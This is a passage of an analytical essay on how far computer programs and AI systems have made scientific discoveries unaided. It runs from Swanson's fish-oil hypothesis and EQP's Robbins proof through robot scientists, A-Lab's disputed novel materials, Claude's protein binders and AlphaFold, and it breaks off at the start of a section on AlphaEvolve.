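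Swanson found the link between fish oil and Raynaud's by accident and mostly by hand, using a computer only to retrieve records. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, describes two searches. The first, on Raynaud's, turned up a few reports of viscous blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched articles on blood factors for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil improved both properties. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he analysed the titles manually. His argument eventually drew on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about Raynaud's.

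Swanson also had personal reasons for choosing this problem. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* reports that he had Raynaud's himself and suffered from migraines, the subject of his next medical hypothesis. It endorses a 2009 critique by Ronald Kostoff and colleagues, who saw the method as a way to find evidence for a hunch the researcher already had.

Swanson outlined a systematic procedure only in 1991, and he and Smalheiser later developed it into a program called ARROWSMITH. Given two sets of article titles, it listed the words that appeared in both, except for about 5,000 words that it always ignored. A separate function suggested topics to pair with the user's own. People still had to pick out the meaningful links, which Swanson and Smalheiser said required "a high level of subject expertise". Yet Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank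 inferred literature relationships*, credits the 1986 fish oil discovery to ARROWSMITH, which did not exist at the time.

Later attempts to repeat the discovery suggest that the hard and valuable step was thinking of fish oil, which Swanson did himself. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) started with both Raynaud's and fish oil. Titles about Raynaud's contained 4,554 different terms and titles about fish oil contained 1,059, but only 27 terms appeared in both. Those 27 included blood viscosity and two of Swanson's other links, and a person could check them all quickly. Wren gave a program only Raynaud's and had it rank everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program counted shared connections, and 1,512th under the more refined measure that Wren was proposing. Those ranks are fairly high in a network of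 112,805 items, but a researcher working down either list would have had to reject more than a thousand other ideas before reaching fish oil.

Clinical evidence came quickly. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) randomly assigned 32 patients to capsules of fish oil or olive oil. In the fish oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, benefited. Researchers could no longer induce an attack in five of eleven such patients on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

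Swanson (1989) presented an early report of the trial as support for his method in a letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. The trial did support his hypothesis, but the result for primary Raynaud's depended on a few patients. Fifteen years later, Wren searched for other clinical studies and found only one. It reported no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease, which fits the earlier finding.

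Swanson's hypothesis about magnesium deficiency and migraine attracted more follow-up. By 1996 more than a dozen research groups had reported either a deficiency in migraine patients or a benefit from supplements. But the method never became a routine source of discoveries. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main groups in the field. Experiments have confirmed some of them, but biomedical researchers have made little use of the tools.

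### Graffiti's conjectures and MECHEM's pathways

Programs did more of the creative work in graph theory, the study of networks of points joined by lines. In the mid-1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote Graffiti, a program that made conjectures about these networks, called graphs. It stored a collection of graphs and numerical properties of each, such as the average distance between its points. It proposed inequalities between these properties and discarded any that failed for a stored graph. Further rules removed conjectures that were trivial or added nothing to earlier ones. If a mathematician found a counterexample, Fajtlowicz could add it to the collection.

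One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the average distance between points in a graph is never more than the graph's independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no two directly joined. For four points joined in a row, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average about 1.67, and the independence number is 2. Checking more examples could not prove the conjecture for all graphs. Fan Chung proved it in the *Journal of Graph Theory* in 1988.

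Graffiti passed a harder test than AM had, because mathematicians with no stake in the program thought its conjectures were worth their time. It still fell short of Żytkow's standard for a discoverer, because it only proposed the inequality and Chung justified it. Fajtlowicz had also chosen the properties, and Graffiti could not make conjectures about properties nobody had defined for it.

Raúl Valdés-Pérez, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, used a program called MECHEM to look for the steps by which chemical reactions might occur. Chemists can often identify what goes into a reaction and what comes out without knowing the steps in between, which may involve short-lived molecules that they can't observe. MECHEM searched for sequences of simple steps that would account for the observed products, starting with the simplest explanations and introducing unseen molecules only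 when necessary. A chemist could look at the results, add a constraint such as ruling out an implausible kind of molecule, and run the search again.

Like DENDRAL's generator, MECHEM was useful because it was thorough. Darden (1997), in *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery*, wrote that it could find pathways chemists had missed, and noted that people tend to settle on one hypothesis before considering the alternatives. But a complete list of possibilities may leave most of the work to do. In 1998 Valdés-Pérez and four co-authors published experimental tests of 41 mechanisms that the program had generated for one reaction. Chemists had to find out which mechanisms fitted the experiments.

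### EQP and the Robbins conjecture

The strongest case for a machine's contribution came from algebra. Boolean algebra is the mathematics of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three rules are enough to define it. Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" don't matter. With + for "or" and n for "not", the third is:

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

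Herbert Robbins soon suggested replacing it with a slightly simpler equation:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Every Boolean algebra obeys Robbins's equation, as is easy to check. Robbins and Huntington could not prove the converse, that everything obeying the equation and the two rules about order and grouping is a Boolean algebra. The logician Alfred Tarski and his students later tried and failed too.

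In October 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, found the missing argument after about eight days of computing. It worked by contradiction. The program substituted part of one equation into a matching part of another, simplified the result, and kept it if it was short enough. It repeated this until a new equation contradicted its starting assumption. The final proof used fewer than twenty of the many thousands of equations the program generated.

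People had made this search possible through both programming and mathematics. McCune built the rules about order and grouping into EQP's matching procedure so that it didn't waste time on rearrangements of the same expression. He also limited the length of equations and tried different search settings. Years earlier, Steve Winker had shown that a Robbins algebra must be Boolean if it contains two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C), so EQP didn't have to derive all of Boolean algebra. It assumed that no such pair existed and looked for a contradiction.

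Winker's lemma matters more for forecasting than for deciding how much credit EQP deserves. A mathematician who had used the lemma to finish the proof in 1996 would have received credit for solving the Robbins problem, and it would be odd to judge a program more strictly. The lemma matters for forecasting because it turned an open-ended question into a search for one short equation, and EQP had no way to find such a reduction for the next problem. The program was well suited to questions that people could state in a few equations, but such questions are a small part of mathematics.

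### Langley's seven cases

In *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (1998), Pat Langley, one of the creators of BACON, reviewed seven new results from the scientific literature and identified five points at which developers or users can steer a discovery program. They can formulate the scientific question as a task that a program can perform, choose the representation, select or clean the data, adjust the algorithm, and filter and interpret the output. The table gives examples of what people did in each case.

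| Program and field | Result | Examples of human help |
|---|---|---|
| AutoClass, astronomy | New classes of stars | Corrected and rescaled the measurements; interpreted the classes |
| RL, toxicology | Rules for predicting which chemicals cause cancer in rodents | Simplified the variables; told the program which kinds of rules to prefer |
| Progol, chemistry | A structural feature linked to genetic mutations | Described molecules by their atoms and bonds; selected compounds that older methods handled badly |
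| DAVICCAND, metallurgy | Numerical laws for the behaviour of slags | Chose which variables to compare and which data to group together |
| Graffiti, mathematics | Conjectures about graphs | Defined the properties; proved or refuted the conjectures |
| LAGRAMGE, ecology | An equation for the growth of algae in a lake | Specified the allowed forms of equation; drew curves to fill gaps in the data |
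| MECHEM, chemistry | Reaction pathways | Added chemical constraints; tested the candidates |

The AutoClass case shows how much a result could depend on seemingly small decisions by people. The program sorted 5,425 infrared spectra into 77 classes, some of them new to astronomers. But the developers received the spectra scaled to the same peak height, and got sensible classes only after rescaling them to the same total area. They also had to correct some physically impossible negative light intensities that earlier processing had introduced. Afterwards they ran AutoClass on its own classes to form larger groups, and astronomers worked out what the groups meant.

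Earlier critics had discounted programs' achievements because of this sort of help. Langley recommended it as the best way to use discovery software and wanted future systems to make it easier. His seven cases are good evidence that people and programs working together can produce publishable science. We can't tell from them how much of the help was necessary, because he did not compare them with the same programs running unaided or with scientists working without the programs. He also chose successes, so the success rate over all attempts is unknown.

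Of the five kinds of help, representation seems to have been the hardest to replace. In *Some Recent Human-Computer Discoveries in Science and What Accounts for Them*, Valdés-Pérez (1995) examined findings in biology, chemistry and physics that he and his collaborators had published. He concluded that each had depended on a new representation of the task, which let the program search a space that earlier work had not explored. The representation could borrow pieces from other sciences. Many researchers had drawn a different lesson from DENDRAL, that a program's power comes mainly from how much expert knowledge it contains.

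Valdés-Pérez was explaining his own successes, which are a weak test of his account, but the other cases fit it. Progol needed a way to describe molecules as atoms and bonds, and LAGRAMGE needed a set of plausible forms for its equation. Epstein went further in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, writing that with the right representation "discovery becomes nearly effortless". This claim is too strong for EQP, which needed eight days of computing after people had set up the problem.

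Valdés-Pérez (1996), in *Computer science research on scientific discovery*, objected to holding the programs' dependence on people against them. He compared a program that needs people to a scientist with co-authors, and pointed out that all scientists rely on problems their predecessors solved. This is a fair defence of the research, but a forecaster also needs to know whether the programs could have worked without people. In these cases they could not, because people did work that no program could take over.

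### What the evidence supported in the late 1990s

Press coverage could give a different impression. Down To Earth's *The discovery machine* (1998) said that intelligent programs were beginning to make discoveries "of their own". Its example was work in which the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton and molecular biologists used inductive logic programming, the technique behind Progol. But the article also said that the biologists had supplied the system with knowledge.

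A careful forecaster should have expected more discoveries of this kind, mainly in fields where people could define the possibilities precisely and check the results. Faster computers would extend the searches but do much less to supply new representations, so the pace would depend on how many researchers could recast scientific problems for machines. There was little reason to expect a program to move from chemistry to astronomy without a new team to recast the problems. Valdés-Pérez acknowledged in 1996 that no program had yet made a breakthrough on a major scientific problem.

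Dismissing the field would also have been a mistake. EQP had succeeded where excellent mathematicians had failed, which showed that a program given human help with the setup could still reach results that people could not easily reach. Counting papers at AI conferences would have missed some of the progress. Darden noted that the work was becoming harder to find because so much of it now appeared in scientific journals, which she took as a good sign.

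The record was less informative about how far autonomy could go. Builders who followed Langley's advice designed their programs to work with people, so a lack of autonomous discoveries was partly due to that choice. The most useful new evidence would have been a program that produced publishable results in several unrelated fields without its developers devising a new representation for each. Nothing on Langley's list came close, and a forecaster who saw such a program should have revised their expectations sharply.

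## What happened when machines ran the experiments?

Chemists had to test MECHEM's reaction pathways themselves, and most earlier discovery programs also relied on people for their data. In the 2000s researchers began to build systems that could test their own ideas with laboratory robots. The experiments generally worked, and measurements could settle whether a yeast strain grew differently or whether two proteins stuck together, but not whether a finding was new or important. Two of the best-known systems, Adam and A-Lab, treated some published findings as unknown.

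### Adam and the orphan enzymes

King credits Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system that directly controlled laboratory equipment, in 1990. King's own robots worked on yeast. Genes encode the enzymes that yeast cells use to carry out chemical reactions. If biologists delete the gene for an enzyme that helps make an essential nutrient, the yeast may stop growing until they add that nutrient or a chemical close to it in the pathway that makes it. The chemicals that restore growth are clues to what the deleted gene did.

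*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) described a system that investigated gene function in yeast. Using a logical model of how yeast makes one group of amino acids, the system listed hypotheses about a gene's function, chose an experiment, ran it with a robot, discarded the hypotheses that the result contradicted and started again. It chose experiments about as well as people did. Its strategy cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random. But the builders already knew the answers, and the system was only partly automated.

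Adam, its fully automated successor, worked on a problem without a known answer. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), King, Rowland and colleagues had it look for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which carry out reactions that biologists think occur in yeast but have not linked to a gene. Adam's model of yeast metabolism, written in the logic programming language Prolog, covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals in a network where enzymes connected the chemicals they convert into one another.

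The paper's *Supporting Online Material* explains how Adam formed hypotheses. Adam identified which orphan reactions yeast needed for normal growth by checking whether removing a reaction broke every path to an essential product. It then looked up genes that encode the same type of enzyme in other organisms, searched for yeast genes with similar sequences, and treated each close match as a hypothesis.

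One of the enzymes helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Adam's database held a single gene for it, from a rat, and the search found three similar genes in yeast. Adam then used the model to identify chemicals within two reactions of the enzyme, and had three of them in stock. For each pairing of gene and chemical, Adam grew normal yeast and yeast without the gene, both with and without the chemical, and repeated each combination 24 times. If the gene encoded the enzyme, the chemical should affect the two strains' growth differently.

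King writes that Adam revised the probabilities of its hypotheses in light of the results. The probabilities published for the orphan enzymes instead measure the chance of telling the growth curves apart that accurately if their labels were shuffled at random. A low value is good evidence that deleting the gene changed how the yeast responded, but the proposed enzyme may not be the reason.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The published results break down as follows, with 5% as the threshold for passing the growth test.

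| Growth test | What people found in the literature | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | No earlier evidence for the hypothesis | 12 |
| Passed | Strong earlier evidence for it | 5 |
| Passed | A known function that could explain the growth instead | 1 |
| Failed | Strong earlier evidence for it | 1 |
| Failed | No earlier evidence for it | 1 |

Twelve hypotheses therefore count as new and confirmed, and six already had strong support. Adam treated those six as unresolved because its database was incomplete. The builders reasonably used them as a check on the method, since the method had led Adam to the right genes. But people discovered the overlap by reading the literature after the experiments.

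The growth test also had a weakness that more repetitions would not have fixed. Adam predicted that a gene called BCY1 encodes an enzyme that breaks down glutamine, and all 11 chemicals it tested had the expected kind of effect. But BCY1 was already known to help regulate other enzymes, which alone may explain the result. Adam could not generate that explanation because its model did not include regulation.

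King's group therefore checked the lysine example more directly. They purified the proteins made by the three genes and confirmed in a test tube that each could do the enzyme's job. One of the three was among the six that already had support, so only two of the twelve new findings had direct biochemical confirmation. The evidence for the other ten came from growth curves.

Adam worked largely on its own in the middle steps of research. Once set up, it needed no intellectual help to run its cycles, though its builders advised keeping a technician nearby. People had chosen the problem and the representation. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its researchers helped build the metabolic model, designed the basic format of the experiments and later worked out why biologists had missed these genes.

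### Was it only routine science?

In June 2009 the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams wrote in a letter to *Science* that Adam's builders were "seriously mistaken about the nature of the scientific enterprise". The builders' reply, *Make way for robot scientists* (Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, 2009), identified two premises in the letter. The first was that normal science, which works within existing theories, adds little to knowledge compared with revolutionary science, which replaces them. The second was that machines might do normal science but would never do revolutionary science, because no possible mechanism existed for it.

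The builders answered that accepting the first premise meant dismissing most of what scientists do. They accepted that nobody could yet automate revolutionary science and had already called Adam's findings "modest", but they argued that a mechanism could exist even if critics couldn't imagine one. They proposed that machines could improve gradually, as chess programs had when better hardware and software slowly took them from weak play to world-championship level. They saw a similar continuum in science, from Adam through most human scientists to Darwin and Newton. They added that people and machines might together make revolutionary discoveries that neither could make alone.

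The builders had the stronger argument about routine science. Finding which gene does what takes up many careers, and a machine that did it cheaply would be valuable even if it never proposed a new theory. The chess comparison is weaker, because every chess program plays the same game and learns at the end whether it has won. Adam's mistake over BCY1 came from something missing in its model, and a faster Adam would have made the same mistake. But that gap was no evidence for the forecast of "never" either, which was much stronger than one prototype could support.

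### Eve's malaria compounds

King's next robot, Eve, searched for drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes its three modes. In the first, Eve tested compounds one after another, as drug companies do. In the second, it retested the promising ones at several doses. In the third, it fitted a formula that predicted a compound's activity from its chemical structure, used the formula to choose which compounds to test next, and updated the formula with the results. King regards the third mode as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories.

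Malaria parasites and people both need an enzyme called DHFR, so a useful drug should block the parasite's version but not ours. To test for this, the team replaced the DHFR gene in some yeast with the parasite's gene and in other yeast with the human one, and grew the strains together. A promising compound would slow only the yeast that depended on the parasite's enzyme, while a general poison would slow all of them.

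Eve's best-known find was TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug. In later laboratory tests, the DHFR of one malaria parasite was about 1,000 times more sensitive to TNP-470 than human DHFR was. Other groups had already shown that the compound could inhibit a related malaria parasite, including in mice, so the new finding was that it also acted on DHFR.

Eve identified TNP-470 in its two standard modes, without the learning loop, while working through a library of about 1,600 approved drugs. The team considered that library too small for the loop, which was Eve's third mode. They did run the loop physically, with an initial screen of 4,800 compounds followed by three rounds of 96 that the software selected. To estimate how much money the loop could save, they used stored results from a full screen of 14,400 compounds instead of new experiments. In one simulation,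 the most economical choice was to test between a third and half of the compounds. The simulations are useful evidence about the cost of screening, but they are separate from the discovery that made Eve famous.

Outside experts were divided. In Scientific American's *Robot Scientist Discovers Potential Malaria Drug*, the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe called Eve a natural consequence of existing technology and worried that people would accept its results without examining how it produced them. The drug-discovery consultant Sean Ekins said companies had already found hundreds of more potent antimalarial compounds, and he wanted to see Eve compete with a computational chemist. King wanted this too but said it was hard to organise. He admitted that he had not expected Eve to find anything useful.

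A second lead came from the same library. Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues (2018), in *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target for the antimalarial action*, reported that triclosan, an antibacterial agent used in toothpaste, also blocks the parasite's DHFR. Researchers had known since 2001 that triclosan stopped malaria parasites from growing, but the accepted explanation did not fit the blood stage of infection. Eve's result helped resolve this mismatch. Triclosan was less convincing as a treatment, because studies in infected mice had contradicted each other and chemists might need to modify it. TNP-470 had not progressed far as a treatment either. Eleven years after Eve's paper, *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review of the field, still described it only as having "potential activity against malaria".

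### A-Lab's 41 novel compounds

In November 2023, a Berkeley-led group made a much larger claim. The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis* reported that a robotic system, A-Lab, had made "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets" in 17 days.

The targets were inorganic crystals that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. For each one, machine-learning models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Every crystalline compound produces a characteristic pattern of peaks, so software compared the measured pattern with the one calculated for the target. If the target made up half of the product or less, a planning algorithm used the reactions observed so far to suggest a better recipe.

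Within four months, Leeman, Liu and colleagues had re-examined all 43 claimed successes, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials (*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024).

Their main objection concerned the order of atoms in a crystal. In a solid solution of table salt and potassium chloride, the sodium and potassium atoms randomly occupy the same set of positions. A hypothetical ordered crystal of the same composition would give each element its own fixed positions. The calculations behind A-Lab's targets could represent only ordered crystals. A database search might therefore find no record of the ordered crystal even though chemists had long known the disordered one. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

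Ordering usually adds peaks to the X-ray pattern or changes the strength of existing ones, but the difference may be invisible if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. A good match with the predicted pattern is therefore not enough to establish that a material is new. Leeman and colleagues argued that anyone claiming a new material must also show that no known compound, or mixture of known compounds, explains the measurements equally well. They found that known compounds explained the pattern better in some of A-Lab's samples. In a few others, A-Lab had correctly identified its product, but other chemists had already reported it.

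In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they upheld 36 of the 40 and called four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the reanalysis, and the paper's title no longer includes the word "novel".

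The correction withdraws the novelty claim but accepts only some of the criticism. The revised paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues), maintains that the X-ray patterns of the 36 successes make sense only if the target is present. It also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. By that definition, A-Lab can succeed by making a known material, so much of Leeman and colleagues' analysis is compatible with the corrected figure of 36. The two groups still disagree about the samples that Leeman and colleagues explained as mixtures of other known compounds.

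Little of the success depended on A-Lab learning from its own experiments. In the revised figures, recipes based on the published literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds. The planning algorithm improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to produce at all. Making those six without human advice is a real achievement in laboratory automation, but a much smaller one than discovering 41 materials in 17 days.

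### GNoME's millions of crystals

Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system for predicting stable crystals, on the same day as A-Lab. It proposed about 2.2 million structures, of which roughly 380,000 were the most stable. "Stable" here means that, by calculation, the compound should not break down into competing ones at absolute zero, not that anyone has made it or knows how to. *From prediction to realization* notes that when these predictions appeared, chemists had made only several hundred of the structures.

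Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the predictions in 2024. They thought the method was promising but found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Some of the proposed crystals were close variants of known ones, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that would rule out most applications. Leeman and colleagues had looked at only a small part of the database, but they noticed that disorder had been neglected there, as it had in A-Lab's targets.

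The same problem has recurred since those two projects. Microsoft had a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen made in a laboratory and presented it as a proof of concept for MatterGen, its system for predicting materials. Juelsholt found in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the material was a known disordered compound already in MatterGen's training data.

Making the compound could not have prevented that error. An experiment can show how the atoms in a sample are arranged, but finding out that the material is already known takes a search of prior work by someone who knows which differences between materials matter. Likewise, no growth curve could have revealed that six of Adam's hypotheses already had support in the literature. A laboratory can therefore do all its physical work autonomously and still be wrong about whether it has discovered anything.

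### Claude's protein binders

A campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2026 was better supported, because a laboratory could test its main claim. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, designed small proteins to bind, or attach, to particular target proteins. Many drugs work by binding to a protein in this way. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable data. A sixteenth target gave none because its protein clumped together.

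Adaptyv did not know which model had produced which design, and it measured binding in duplicate at five concentrations. The overall success rate was 27%, while Anthropic gives 10–15% as typical. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, its success rate was 35%. Claude's best protein bound more tightly than the winning entry for five of the six targets on which Adaptyv had held public design competitions.

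Anthropic chose the targets and wrote Claude a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, on how to design proteins. It also supplied papers, internet access and up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips for a single 48-hour session. Publicly available programs, built by specialists for this purpose, generated the protein structures and sequences and predicted how they would fold.

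Claude ran the campaign. It decided which part of each target to aim for, combined the specialist programs, improved the designs over repeated rounds and selected the ones to test. After the start, people only approved access requests, kept the infrastructure running and ordered the designs from the laboratories. Experts often need weeks for this work, so Claude was highly autonomous in the steps it covered. It is less clear how much Claude's judgement contributed to the high success rate, because Anthropic compared the results with past campaigns and competitions, not with experts who had the same programs and computing time.

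The failures varied by target and by model. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein with a smooth surface was confirmed to work. Opus 4.8 produced several binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation for which several expert groups had tried and failed to design binders. Mythos Preview, generally the stronger model, produced none for TNFα, and Anthropic does not know why.

Novelty is a weaker test here than it was for A-Lab. A protein of only 50 amino acids has about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences, so a program can easily write one that nobody has published. The achievement is how often and how tightly the proteins bound. Anthropic still required Claude to check that its designs were original, and included two less familiar targets to limit how much the models could rely on known successes.

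Claude sent off its designs and the campaign ended once they were measured, so the models could not learn from the proteins that failed. Adaptyv describes closing the loop between design and measurement as the next step.

Binding is also only the first thing a drug has to do. A protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does, or it can attach to other proteins as well. Developers still have to find out whether it remains stable, can be manufactured, has the intended effect in living cells and is safe in animals and people. Some of Claude's TNFα binders attach to the human, monkey and mouse versions of the protein, which would make animal studies easier. But effective drugs that block TNFα, including Humira, already exist, so a new one would have to offer patients something those drugs do not.

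## Were the deep-learning successes discoveries by machines?

The best-known deep-learning results in science from 2020 to 2025 came from systems with narrower tasks than Adam or A-Lab had. People specified each task, including what would count as a good answer, and the system made predictions or searched for solutions. Several results were new to science, so calling them discoveries is reasonable. But the machines' autonomy was mostly limited to the search, and people usually had to work out what the results meant.

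### AlphaFold 2 and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one protein's shape can take months or years. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen found that an enzyme stopped working under artificial conditions and recovered when normal conditions returned, which suggested that the sequence of amino acids was enough to determine the shape. For about fifty years, researchers tried to predict the shape from the sequence.

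DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 takes as input a protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins and, where available, the known shapes of similar proteins. The related sequences help because amino acids that are close together in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. The network predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen and estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

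Jumper, Evans and colleagues trained AlphaFold on protein structures that laboratories had released through a public archive by the end of April 2018 (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). They also used an early version to predict about 350,000 more structures, then trained the final version on a mixture of real structures and confident predictions. The method depended on the work of experimenters, who had determined the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins over several decades.

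People had also defined the test. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP competition ask teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped assess the entries, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). The network could not have memorised unreleased structures, so this evidence is much more reliable than a test of a language model whose training data may have included the answers.

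A few of the predictions involved human judgement. According to *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind entered the competition's "human" category, and a researcher checked the predictions before the team submitted them. One target was a transporter, a type of protein that switches between a shape open to the inside of the cell and one open to the outside. The network's first five predictions all showed nearly the same shape. The team knew there should be two, so they gave the network examples of the missing shape and reduced the number of related sequences from 5,702 to 30. The network then produced the other shape. Such interventions were rare, and the team later improved the system until it performed equally well without them.

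A more important human contribution was the choice of question. Battleday and Gershman (2024) point out in *Artificial intelligence for science* that AlphaFold 2 does not solve the original folding problem, which was to explain how a protein chain moves from its unfolded state to its final shape. DeepMind's researchers chose to predict only the final shape, for which they had plenty of data and suitable methods. The predictions are extremely useful, but they are less accurate for proteins with few known relatives and for those whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins.

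Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. In *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences described Hassabis and Jumper's work as developing an AI model to solve a 50-year-old problem. The model produced the predictions using a method that people had invented.

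### Halicin, a known molecule with a new use

Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, began with an ordinary laboratory screen of 2,335 compounds, mostly approved drugs and natural products. They tested each compound on the bacterium *E. coli* and found 120 that cut its growth by at least 80%. They then trained a neural network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would have this effect.

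The researchers applied the network to a library of 6,111 molecules that others had investigated as treatments for human diseases. They tested the 99 highest-scoring molecules that were not in the training data, and 51 worked. About 5% of molecules had worked in the original screen, but the comparison is rough because that screen used a different library and threshold. Only two of the 63 lowest-scoring molecules worked.

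The compound that became famous was 89th in the network's ranking. The researchers picked it from the 51 because it was still in early development and looked unlike the training molecules, and because a second neural network predicted it would have low toxicity. They named it halicin, but chemists already knew it as SU3327, a possible treatment for diabetes.

The new finding was that halicin killed a wide range of bacteria, and it successfully treated two kinds of infection in mice. The claim that halicin differs in structure from conventional antibiotics needs some qualification. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology*, a review, notes that two existing antibiotics, nitrofurantoin and metronidazole, share one of its chemical features, a nitro group on a five-membered ring. The network's predictions also did not explain why halicin should work, so the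 researchers had to run further experiments to learn that it disrupts the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane.

A laboratory could have found halicin without the network by testing the whole library, which was less than half the size of the 14,400-compound screen behind Eve's simulations. The network mainly reduced the number of tests. Stokes and colleagues also used it to search another database of more than 107 million molecules, far more than any laboratory could test. They tried 23 of its suggestions and eight worked, which is stronger evidence than halicin that the network could find molecules people would otherwise have missed.

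### AlphaTensor, FunSearch and automatic scoring

Halicin's discoverers had to check each prediction in a laboratory, but in parts of mathematics and computing, a program can check an answer in seconds. A system can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from the scores. DeepMind applied this approach to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers.

The textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven, with some extra additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Larger matrices can be divided into blocks repeatedly, and a small reduction at each level compounds.

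*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for ways to multiply matrices into a game for a system called AlphaTensor. The game starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the whole calculation. Each move subtracts a piece that corresponds to one multiplication and carries a one-point penalty, and the aim is to reach an array of zeros. Any completed game therefore gives a correct method, and the shortest game gives the method with the fewest multiplications. The researchers designed the game and limited the coefficients that AlphaTensor could use, but they did not know the new solutions beforehand.

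AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it did not beat the existing record of 49 for that size, though it found more than 14,000 different methods that matched it. It did lower the record for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix in ordinary arithmetic, from 80 multiplications to 76.

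People soon beat one of AlphaTensor's other records. It had reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Within days of the announcement, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 with their own search method. A later algorithm needs 93 and also works in ordinary arithmetic.

In 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, in which a language model writes short pieces of code and a program scores what the code produces. The best pieces go back into the model's prompt as examples to improve on. One test problem was about cap sets, collections of points with no three in a line, in a space where each coordinate has three possible values. The card game Set is a four-dimensional version, in which a player can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without creating a valid set.

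FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. Nobody has shown that 512 is the maximum. The researchers had written the part of the program that built the cap set, and FunSearch supplied the rule for choosing which point to add next. For a related problem, mathematicians read FunSearch's code, noticed a symmetry in its solutions and restricted the next search to solutions with that symmetry. This raised the lower bound, from 2.2180 to 2.2202, on how fast cap sets grow as the number of dimensions increases.

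### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

FunSearch could change only 10 to 20 lines of code, but its successor, AlphaEvolve, can work on hundreds. The user supplies a scoring program and a simple starting solution (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Language models suggest changes, the scoring program tests them, and the system keeps promising versions to change further. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions, while FunSearch used millions.

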